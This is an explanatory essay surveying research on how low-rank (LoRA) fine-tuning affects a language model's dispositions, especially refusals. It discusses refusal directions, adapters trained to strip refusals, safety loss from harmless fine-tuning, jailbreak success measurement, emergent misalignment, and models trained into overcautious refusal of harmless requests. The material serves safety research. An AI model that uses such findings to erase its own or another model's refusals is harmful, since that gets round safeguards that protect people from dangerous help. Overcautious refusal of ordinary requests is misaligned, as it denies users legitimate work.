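# How much of a model's disposition survives low-rank fine-tuning

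## What low-rank fine-tuning changes and what a disposition is

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes how a language model behaves without altering the model's own weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It trains a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, and adds the adapter's output to the model's own calculations. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) as a way to fit one large model to many tasks with fewer resources than full retraining. It is now the leading method of its kind, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*.

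People mostly apply low-rank fine-tuning to models that already have settled habits. A typical assistant model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, has a recognizable tone, and voices some opinions but not others. An adapter trained on tax questions may weaken these habits or leave them intact. An adapter trained to stop refusals may remove the habit of refusing or only suppress it. To tell these outcomes apart, we first need to know where the habits came from.

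### From text predictor to assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages. The first is pretraining, in which they adjust the model's weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one such project at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The project's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took roughly 56 days to produce, of which about 47 went to pretraining and its extensions.

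After pretraining alone, a model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted a strong pretrained-only model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

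Assistant training, also known as post-training, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text is far smaller in volume and more carefully selected. This stage teaches the model the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions.

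Preference optimization comes next. Instead of one answer to imitate, the training data contain pairs of answers to the same request, with a mark showing which one people (or another AI model) preferred. Older methods first trained a separate "reward model" to predict these preferences and then used reinforcement learning to chase its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, DPO, that works on the pairs directly. For a request x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

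−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference copy, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the reference copy as the starting line. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from that copy. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Refusals and tone come largely from post-training.

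### Two meanings of "base model"

In the strict sense, a base model has only been pretrained, with no assistant training. Ettinger and colleagues use the term this way for Olmo 3 Base. *Represented but misread* (2026) also uses it this way in comparing six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions.

In the loose sense, a base model is whatever model an adapter is attached to, and "parent model" is a clearer name. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has a "base model" field for the information page of every fine-tuned model. The sample entry in its *Model Cards* is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat assistant. In *LoRA*, the manual page for its adapter software, the phrase mostly means the parent, but the company uses the strict sense when it advises training one variant on "the base model, not an instruction- or chat-tuned checkpoint".

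Most studies of how adapters affect disposition start from a model that is already an assistant. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, attached adapters to 18 models and called all of them the base model, though only three were pretrained-only. Fourteen were instruction-tuned, and one had been trained on instructions but not on preferences. So when a researcher reports that an adapter left "the base model's" refusals in place, the finding usually concerns a late and comparatively brief stage of training, and it is weak evidence about anything the model learned in pretraining.

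Even the strict sense is now a little imprecise. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. Their pretrained-only model had therefore already seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

### What the adapter adds

Most of the work inside a language model is multiplication. A layer takes a list of numbers, x, that represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. LoRA replaces W with

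W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The parent's matrix, W, stays frozen. Training changes only A and B, the adapter's two thin matrices. The rank, r, is the number of rows in A and of columns in B. The constant α scales the adapter's contribution, and dividing α by r means the developer doesn't have to retune everything after changing the rank.

A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4096-by-16 matrix B and a 16-by-4096 matrix A. Each has 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072 in total, or 0.78% as many as the original matrix. When Hu and colleagues attached rank-4 adapters to some of the matrices of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

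The product BA is a full 4096-by-4096 matrix, so the adapter can change nearly every entry of W. The 0.78% figure compares parameter counts and doesn't measure how much behavior can change. Each row of A pairs with one column of B. The adapter computes how far x points along the row, then adds that much of the column to the output. Rank limits the variety of the change by limiting the number of these pairs, to sixteen per weight matrix here. But developers now commonly attach adapters to every weight matrix in every layer, and later layers build on the changes made in earlier ones. Thinking Machines Lab found that on datasets typical of post-training, LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning, which trains every weight directly.

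The frozen weights survive by construction. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of its parent, and W holds the same numbers at the end as at the beginning. Behavior has no such guarantee. For every input the model computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, and standard LoRA has no switch that drops the second term when a request has nothing to do with the training data. (A variant, Activated LoRA, does have one: the adapter starts working only after a set phrase appears in the input.)

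Gröger and colleagues measured how uniform this addition is. For each input, they compared the adapted model's internal state with its parent's and calculated how closely the change matched the average direction of change. The similarity was 0.91 across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and 0.84 across nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or persona, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This suggests that an adapter mostly shifts the model's internal state in the same way for every input. But they measured this within each task, so the results don't show how strong the shift would be on an unrelated request, such as a dangerous one.

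Removing the adapter restores the parent exactly, as long as the two haven't been merged. DPO needs a fixed reference copy of the model, and PyTorch's *disable_adapter* supplies one by temporarily switching the adapter off, so the parent serves as the reference. One server can also answer some requests in a batch with the parent alone and others with different adapters.

Merging means computing W′ once and storing it in place of W. Someone who still has the adapter can subtract it to recover W, apart from rounding errors, but this isn't possible with only the merged file. Hugging Face also lists settings under which turning off the adapter does not restore the parent. One option trains the parent's bias terms along with the adapter. The PiSSA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA variants change the parent's weights before training begins.

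Deleting the adapter restores the parent model exactly, however thoroughly the adapter had overridden it, because the parent's weights are stored unchanged. This is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the parent's disposition survives in the combined model while the adapter is on, which is the harder question.

### Four senses in which a disposition may survive

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines a disposition as a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Dispositions differ from abilities, since a model that knows chemistry keeps that knowledge whether it refuses or grants a request for nerve agents. Because a model's output is partly random, a single refusal is weak evidence of a disposition, which has to be measured as a rate over many questions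 and repeated answers.

Suppose a parent model refuses to help plan burglaries, and a company fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts. The refusal may survive in four senses, each with its own test.

In the simplest sense, a disposition survives fine-tuning if the model still refuses harmful requests. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of such requests that the model declines. A related measure is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as eliciting the unwanted behavior. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another AI model that scores each answer.

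The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack that only repeated the same harmful requests had a success rate of 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when an AI judge read the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Many replies evidently contained neither a refusal nor real help, so the attack success rate is not 100% minus the refusal rate. The number of attempts also matters. A model that complies one time in ten will comply at least once in twenty independent tries about 88% of the time.

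Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates from different studies often cannot support a ranking. Both rates have to estimate the same quantity accurately. Their paper covers attacks through prompts and excludes attacks on the weights, but the same problem applies to fine-tuned models. The safest comparison uses the same questions, settings and judge before and after the adapter is added. A judge's constant biases then cancel, as Kaplan argues, though a phrase-matching judge can still make errors if fine-tuning changes the wording of refusals.

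Measuring persistence, the fraction of an earlier training effect that remains, also requires testing the pretrained-only model. If that model refuses 10% of harmful requests, the assistant trained from it refuses 90%, and the assistant refuses 70% after low-rank fine-tuning, then 60 of the original 80 points remain and persistence is 75%. Without the 10% baseline, a study can report the 20-point drop but not the persistence.

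A disposition may also survive only in some contexts. The customer-service model might refuse burglary questions in a plain chat but answer them when they are formatted as support tickets. An average over all the questions would hide this difference, so the same rates have to be measured separately for each topic, language, format and set of operator instructions. Out-of-domain questions, on topics or in formats that the fine-tuning data did not contain, matter most. Even a routine setting can affect the result. When Kaplan switched off a model's step-by-step reasoning, its answers showed changes that had barely appeared when it reasoned first.

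The disposition may also be present internally without being expressed. Testing for that means looking at activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A list of 4096 numbers defines a point in a 4096-dimensional space, and some directions in that space correspond to recognizable traits. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations over responses that show a trait and subtract the average over responses that don't. Researchers can then measure how far a new activation lies along it. If burglary requests still move the adapted model's activations along the parent's refusal direction even though the model answers them, something of the old disposition remains. But the direction might only track the recognition that a request is harmful, without any inclination to refuse. A stronger test than measuring activations is to add or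 subtract the direction while the model runs and see whether refusals appear or disappear.

The last possibility is that the disposition no longer shows in behavior but is easy to restore. We can measure this by counting how many examples or training steps it takes to bring the refusals back. Refusing is a simple habit that any model might pick up quickly, so we have to compare this count with the count for a pretrained-only model learning to refuse for the first time. If the adapted assistant relearns it much faster, the earlier training has left a trace.

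In a stricter version of this test, Gröger and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single learned vector per layer, the same for every input. Average accuracy across their 17 tasks was 0.746 with the vectors, 0.745 with a rank-8 adapter and 0.620 for the unadapted models. Because the vectors don't vary with the input, any difference between two answers has to come from the frozen weights. They did not try this with refusals, but if the vectors restored refusals of burglary requests without affecting answers to questions about lost parcels, the ability to tell the two apart would already have been in the model. However, the vectors could also store an arbitrary cipher that no model had seen in pretraining, so Gröger and colleagues count a capacity as already present only when the vectors work on inputs that were absent from their training.

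## Evidence from weights and activations

The per-layer vectors that matched a rank-8 adapter came from a larger experiment, in which Gröger and colleagues asked whether an adapter teaches a model anything new or mostly brings out what it could already do. This matters for persistence because an adapter that only brings out one of the parent's existing modes may leave the others, including its usual refusals, intact and easy to recover, while one that teaches the model new behavior might damage them.

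### Splitting an adapter's output in two

Let ΔW stand for everything the adapter adds to a weight matrix, which is (α/r)BA. When the model has read an input x and is about to answer, a list of numbers z(x) arrives at that matrix, and the adapter adds ΔWz(x) to the result. Let μ be the average of z(x) over many inputs that the adapter never saw in training. Then

ΔWz(x) = ΔWμ + ΔW(z(x) − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, while the second varies across inputs and averages to zero. If an adapter shifts the activations for one question by 9 units along some direction and those for another by 11, the shared part is 10 and the varying parts are −1 and +1.

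Any adapter can be split this way, so the question is how much each term matters. Gröger and colleagues measured this with rank-8 adapters on their 18 models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Besides the 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, they used nine behaviors in three groups. Four "traits" had the model answer in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. Three "transformations" applied a simple rule, such as repeating the input or returning its last word. Two "maps", a letter cipher and a 26-word lookup table, were arbitrary, so the model could learn them only from the training data.

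The shared part made up 89% of what the adapters added, measured by average squared length. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model's internal states already have a lot in common, which alone makes an adapter's effect look uniform. An untrained adapter filled with random numbers still made changes with a similarity to their average direction of 0.84 on the tasks and 0.66 on the behaviors, compared with 0.91 and 0.84 for trained adapters.

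Two interventions give better evidence. Gröger and colleagues kept only the shared part of the adapter's output in one and subtracted that part in the other, then measured how much of the adapter's gain over the parent remained.

| Benchmarks | Gain kept with the shared part only | Gain kept with the shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
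| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

Over all nine behaviors, the shared part alone kept 86% of the gain. The two figures in each row can add up to more than 100% because sometimes either part alone can produce most of the gain. This was clearest on the tasks, where two other ways of removing the shared part left 84% and 75% of the gain. The traits depended on the shared part much more than the tasks did.

The figures also depend on where in the prompt the researchers took the average μ. They normally took it at the last token, and the shared part then kept 87% of the gain on traits. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, it kept only 55%. So the adapter's push just before the model answers is the one that matters for a trait.

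### Bringing out what the parent could already do

If a constant push is enough, it should be possible to train one directly. The per-layer vectors were pushes trained this way, and Gröger and colleagues call a set of them a shift adapter. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a shift adapter has about 43,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 adapter.

The two kinds of adapter seem to learn much the same solution. The shift adapter's vectors had an average similarity of 0.64 to the shared part of a separately trained low-rank adapter, compared with 0.06 for a random one. One method typically solved 82% of the questions that the other newly solved, compared with 51% expected by chance.

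Training on very few examples shows the difference between bringing out an ability and storing new content. With eight examples of a trait, a shift adapter reached 59% of the gain it made with 80, measured on instructions it had never seen. With eight entries of the lookup table, it answered 28% of the prompts that needed one of those entries and 0.1% of the prompts that needed any other. The model can already write in a pirate voice, so eight examples are enough to bring it out, but they contain no information about the rest of an arbitrary table.

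Gröger and colleagues conclude that the parent already holds most of the expertise and that adaptation brings it out. They found an exception early in pretraining, when they trained adapters to make checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, answer in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, low-rank adapters managed at least 40 of the scripts and shift adapters only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, shift adapters managed 38 to 41. A low-rank adapter can therefore supply something its parent lacks, but it rarely needs to when the parent is well trained.

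This is encouraging for persistence, but only indirectly, and the way the researchers made the training data is one reason for caution. To teach the pirate trait, they told the parent in a system prompt to talk like a pirate, recorded its answers, and trained the adapter to reproduce them without the system prompt. The parent could therefore produce every trait before training, so it is not very surprising that a small update was enough. Training a model to hold a value that no prompt can elicit would be a harder test.

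The traits also involved language, persona and format rather than values or refusals, and a model can adopt a new persona while still refusing dangerous requests. The "gain" measures only how well the new behavior took hold, so an adapter could keep all of its gain whether the parent's refusals vanished or stayed the same.

Gröger and colleagues checked for side effects only on accuracy. They tested each shift adapter on the 16 tasks it was not trained for, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on average, the same as with random vectors of equal size. This suggests that abilities mostly survive a constant push, at least a lightly trained one. Dispositions may be more vulnerable. The push applies to dangerous requests as much as to any others, so its effect on refusals should depend on whether it points against whatever produces them, such as the refusal direction that other researchers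 have found in model activations. We can't determine whether it does from the push's size and uniformity alone.

### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Low-rank fine-tuning has fewer ways to change a model than full fine-tuning, so we might expect it to preserve more of the parent. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by training Llama-2-7B, a pretrained-only model from 2023, on code or mathematics with both methods. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

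After training on coding instructions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on the forgetting tests and a model with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509. The rank-64 adapter had also learned less about coding, so it might have forgotten less because it had changed less. But a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on coding problems (0.498 against 0.497) and still forgot less. The advantage was much smaller in mathematics, where the rank-256 adapter scored 0.567 for forgetting and full fine-tuning scored 0.559. In general, higher ranks learned more and forgot more.

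Later work has mostly overturned the "learns less" half of "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" for post-training. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the adapter covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward blocks that hold most of a model's weights, and has enough capacity for the dataset. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also has to be about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace for a while, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

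In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Each attempt at a problem earns a single reward, which carries roughly one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters.

Thinking Machines Lab measured learning but not forgetting. Still, the result removes one reason to expect an old disposition to persist. Whether to refuse a request is probably much simpler to learn than a large reasoning dataset, so a low rank is unlikely to stop an adapter from reversing a model's disposition to refuse.

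In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested whether low-rank adapters forget less than full fine-tuning by comparing models with equal accuracy on the new task. The adapters usually forgot less, but with some choices of learning rate and α they forgot more than full fine-tuning did, at nearly the same task accuracy.

The researchers traced this forgetting to a pattern in the weights. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a set of directions, called singular vectors, each with a number, its singular value, for how strongly the matrix acts along it. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest singular vectors after fine-tuning with all those of the original matrix. They call a vector y from the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

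maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the original matrix's singular vectors, cos measures how closely two directions agree, and ε is a chosen threshold. In other words, an intruder dimension resembles none of the directions that were there before.

Low-rank adapters added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, and did so in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the existing directions and almost never produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest.

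To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the intruders' singular values after training. The models again became much better at predicting text like their pretraining data, and accuracy on the new task barely dropped. Scaling down other directions did not have this effect. This suggests that much of the forgetting came from a few directions that contributed little to accuracy on the new task.

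Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters look much more alike in activations than in weights. Gröger and colleagues found that each method shifts activations in nearly the same direction for different inputs, with a similarity across inputs of 0.90 for full fine-tuning and 0.91 for low-rank adapters. When they trained the same matrices an adapter would modify, but without limiting the rank, the shared part made up 95% of the update, compared with 90% for low-rank adapters. Used alone, that part kept only 69% of the gain on traits, compared with 87% for low-rank adapters. So the low rank doesn't cause the shared shift, although low-rank adapters rely on it somewhat more.

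Low-rank fine-tuning can still cause substantial forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA substantially reduced performance on the original model's skills, and penalizing departures from the original model recovered roughly four percentage points.

None of this is direct evidence about refusals or values. Biderman et al. and Shuttleworth et al. measured general skills and text prediction, and started from pretrained-only models, which had no assistant disposition to lose. Their results make it plausible that low-rank fine-tuning often preserves more of the parent model than full fine-tuning does, but the exceptions show that training settings can matter more than the choice of method.

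### How much of an adapter its behavior needs

Another way to study an adapter is to compress it until its behavior disappears. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the gain remains after compression to r bits per adapter value as

Retain(r) = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L_raw)

where L₀ is the frozen parent's prediction error on unseen examples, L_raw is the error with the full adapter, and Lᵣ is the error with the compressed one. The "behavioral rate" is the smallest r that keeps at least 90% of the gain.

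This rate depends on the parent model as well as the data. For the same mathematics data, it was 0.41 bits per value with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model specialized in mathematics.

David and colleagues also found that numerical distance between weights is a poor guide to behavior. They compressed one adapter to about one bit per value in two ways. The method that reproduced the weights slightly more accurately kept 3% of the adapter's gain on grade-school math problems, while the other kept 86%. By the same logic, the distance between a fine-tuned model's weights and its parent's is weak evidence about how much of the parent's disposition remains.

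Compression can also repair an adapter. The researchers trained the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B on math problems whose final answers were correct but whose worked explanations came from other problems. Its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%, above the original 77.6%. The adapter's strongest directions did most of the harm, while directions of middling strength helped. Reducing the update to one direction and scaling it down also recovered most of the accuracy, so part of the problem was that the update was too large.

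Results on tasks outside training matter more for persistence. On harder math problems, an ordinary adapter trained on the undamaged data kept only 44% of the parent's accuracy. The compressed version of the corrupted adapter kept 97%, and update size did not fully explain the difference. An adapter that improves performance on its training task can therefore cut accuracy on a related task by more than half, even though the parent's weights are unchanged.

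This contrasts with the tiny side effects that Gröger and colleagues found, but they tested shift adapters after short training runs, while David and colleagues tested low-rank adapters after 2,000 training steps on 32,000 examples. I expect the length of training explains part of the gap, though neither experiment isolates its effect.

The findings on intruder dimensions and compression both suggest that an adapter's side effects can be partly separated from its intended effect. If this is also true of lost refusals, a developer might restore them by trimming the adapter while keeping the new skill. But David and colleagues studied deliberately corrupted data, did not test refusals, and left open whether ordinary fine-tuning errors have the same structure.

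### Where the new behavior arises

A model processes the prompt before it writes an answer. For each token, every attention layer stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which the model uses when it produces later tokens. In a standard language model, these stored keys and values, called the KV cache, are the only way earlier tokens affect later ones.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested whether an adapter acts mainly while the model reads or while it writes. They had the adapted model read a prompt and then gave its KV cache to the unmodified parent, which wrote the answer. They also had the parent read and the adapted model write. The experiments covered 12 kinds of training on three instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

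Four of the trained behaviors were conventions: answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step despite instructions not to. Four were dispositions. One was agreeing with false claims about geography, and the other three were cases of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on narrow harmful data. Other researchers have linked emergent misalignment to a few persona directions. The last four behaviors were capabilities, such as extracting records in a strict format or transcribing Georgian words phonetically.

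Conventions generally transferred with the cache. When the parent generated answers using a cache from the German-trained Qwen2.5 model, 78% to 97% of them were in German, depending on the learning rate. Dispositions transferred substantially. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave clearly misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the parent on its own never did. When the parent used the adapted model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far, it gave such answers 4.8% of the time. Capabilities mostly did not transfer.

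The reverse swap showed the same division. When the parent processed the prompt, the adapted models mostly lost their new conventions and much of their new dispositions, while their capabilities were generally more robust. Changing which model processes the prompt can therefore restore the parent's behavior for a trained disposition without any retraining.

A few tokens had most of the influence, mainly those in the system prompt and in the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the answer. These tokens are identical in every training example, so training can easily use them to store a change that should apply to every request. Loos and Eberle suggest that for such behaviors an adapter may work like a learned steering signal, which activates something the parent can already express. Gröger and colleagues reached a similar result by switching adapters on and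 off. Across six behaviors and tasks, an adapter kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model processed the prompt, and 12% when it was active only while the model generated the answer.

The effect of using the parent's cache depended on the learning rate. Loos and Eberle mostly trained at 0.00001, where the parent's cache completely removed the habit of answering in German. At 0.0001, 64% of answers stayed in German, and at 0.0002, 86% did. Models trained to refuse harmless requests still refused every time at 0.0001. David and colleagues trained at 0.0002, and Gröger and colleagues used the same rate for their behaviors, so many adapters in use may be harder to undo this way than Loos and Eberle's main results suggest. Rank mattered only at higher learning rates, and full fine-tuning behaved like low-rank fine-tuning at a learning rate about eight times higher.

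The researchers added the refusals in this experiment as a new habit, so they are weak evidence about whether the parent's own refusals of dangerous requests survive an adapter. But those refusals also seem to depend on how a model reads the prompt. Loos and Eberle cite work by Lin and colleagues (2026), who gave instruction-tuned models the cache of their base models and found that most became more harmful. In other research they cite, the signals for refusal were found at the chat-template tokens, where adapters also make many of their most influential changes. Training an adapter on harmless data could therefore weaken refusals, even if the data included no dangerous requests.

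## Experiments that remove or add refusals

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used adapter training to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter chat model to about 1%, at low cost. An adapter trained to remove refusals can therefore remove nearly all of them. But most people train adapters for ordinary tasks, so the more important questions are how many refusals a model loses by accident and whether another adapter can restore them.

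### The refusal direction

Such a small update can be enough because refusal seems to depend on very little of what happens inside a model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model, they found a "refusal direction" by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, then refused to list the benefits of yoga, which it called potentially harmful.

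Even a rank-1 adapter can cancel or add a single direction, but this doesn't prove that fine-tuning removes refusals this way.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. The kinds included refusing to help with crimes, refusing to give professional advice, and declining questions that lacked necessary information. The directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but distinct.

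Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. One direction made it stress that it wasn't human, and another made it talk about illegality.

Erasing directions revealed more of a difference. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for one kind of refusal, the models usually answered fewer than a quarter of the prompts from a mixed set that they had previously refused. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds raised this to between 70% and 87%. They conclude that refusals share a common core, and that each kind also has parts of its own. An adapter could therefore weaken some kinds of refusal and spare others, and a test that covers only one kind would miss this.

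An adapter might also suppress the parent model's refusals even if its change to the model doesn't point against the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a compliant-persona direction that reduces refusals. This direction's similarity to the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, where −1 would mean exact opposites.

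### Refusals lost to harmless training

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary low-rank fine-tuning on grade-school math problems substantially weakened refusals in two chat models, though less than fine-tuning on openly harmful data did. The paper also proposes a defense against such losses.

Fine-tuning on arithmetic can change how a model responds to a request for a weapon. According to *DataShield* (2026), harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's perception of harm intact but makes it more compliant in general. This is plausible because almost every example in an ordinary dataset shows an assistant doing what the user asked.

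*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few unusual examples cause most of the damage. Harmless examples were ranked by how similar their effect on the weights was to that of harmful data, and a model was fully fine-tuned on the 100 least similar. The model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra refusal training, had refused every harmful test request before fine-tuning. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 54% of them, compared with 83% after training on 100 random examples. Avoiding the examples most similar to harmful data therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

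The training objective may matter too. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained low-rank adapters with six objectives on questions about math, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They then tried five standard jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Two of the objectives were supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The other four were:

- ORPO, which imitates good answers while also pushing down the probability of bad ones.
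- KL-regularized fine-tuning, which penalizes the model for drifting away from its parent's answers.
- Inoculation prompting, which adds open requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model associates such behavior with being asked for it.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a marker for "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt.

The choice of training objective made little difference to safety up to 50,000 tokens. From about 200,000 tokens, safety varied more by objective, and jailbreak success rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of math, the Llama model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the math problems. With inoculation prompting, the attack success rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

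Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective becomes a major influence on safety as training continues. Their averages offer less support for this. Averaged over all attacks and amounts of training, attack success rates on the legal dataset ranged only from 11.8% to 12.3% across objectives, well within the margin of error. On the math dataset, KL-regularized fine-tuning had the highest average, 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning, even though the paper recommends it as protective. Averaging over training amounts could hide differences that appear late in training, but the ranking of objectives evidently depends a lot on the attack and the stage of training.

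The comparison also wasn't entirely equal, because DPO and ORPO need rejected answers and the researchers included unsafe answers among them. Supervised fine-tuning didn't have these safety examples, which may partly explain ORPO's good results.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how far the models endorsed narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic statements. Endorsement barely changed until 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, when supervised fine-tuning increased it most. Inoculation prompting, which had helped against jailbreaks, did little to prevent this change, whereas ORPO and KL-regularized fine-tuning almost completely prevented it. So a model's refusals don't reliably indicate whether the rest of its disposition has survived.

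### Reading safety scores alongside capability

Refusals can decline early in fine-tuning and then recover with more training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four chat models on five harmless datasets and tested the models on 1,840 unsafe requests after each pass through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then rarer again. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been before fine-tuning. The researchers don't know why safety recovers.

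They argue that a safety score is of little use unless we also know how well the model works. People who fine-tune a model for a task normally keep the version that performs best on it, so that version's safety is what matters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate versions gave harmful answers to between 3.6% and 7.8% of the unsafe requests, depending on the task, compared with 5.1% for the parent.

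Models trained on multiple-choice science questions often answered everything with a single letter, including unsafe requests. Llama Guard, the AI model used to judge the answers, labeled many of these letters unsafe. This inflated the measured rate of harmful answers, which rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The rates therefore counted the models' lost ability to hold a conversation as a loss of safety.

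A model that has lost its general abilities can also score well on safety tests. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), full fine-tuning on safety data alone left a Mistral model with a jailbreak success rate of 0.05% on one test. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.8% to 0.2%, while guessing would give about 25%. Manual inspection showed that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions.

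Even for coherent models, safety results can depend on the test. After training on math, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than its parent model on one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' sets of questions and less safe on another. They recommend always measuring the coherence of a model's answers alongside their safety. This wouldn't resolve conflicting test results, but it would identify models that only produce letters.

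### Low-rank adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues compared the two methods directly by training models on Alpaca, a harmless dataset of general instructions. Before training, the Llama parent gave harmful answers to 6.2% of harmful requests and scored 68.6% on MMLU. The Qwen parent gave harmful answers to 7.3% and scored 74.3% on MMLU.

| Parent and method | Harmful answers, 100 examples | Harmful answers, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
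|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Training adapters on 100 examples left the models' refusals intact, while full fine-tuning removed most of them. With 5,000 examples, adapter training also removed many of Llama's refusals but few of Qwen's.

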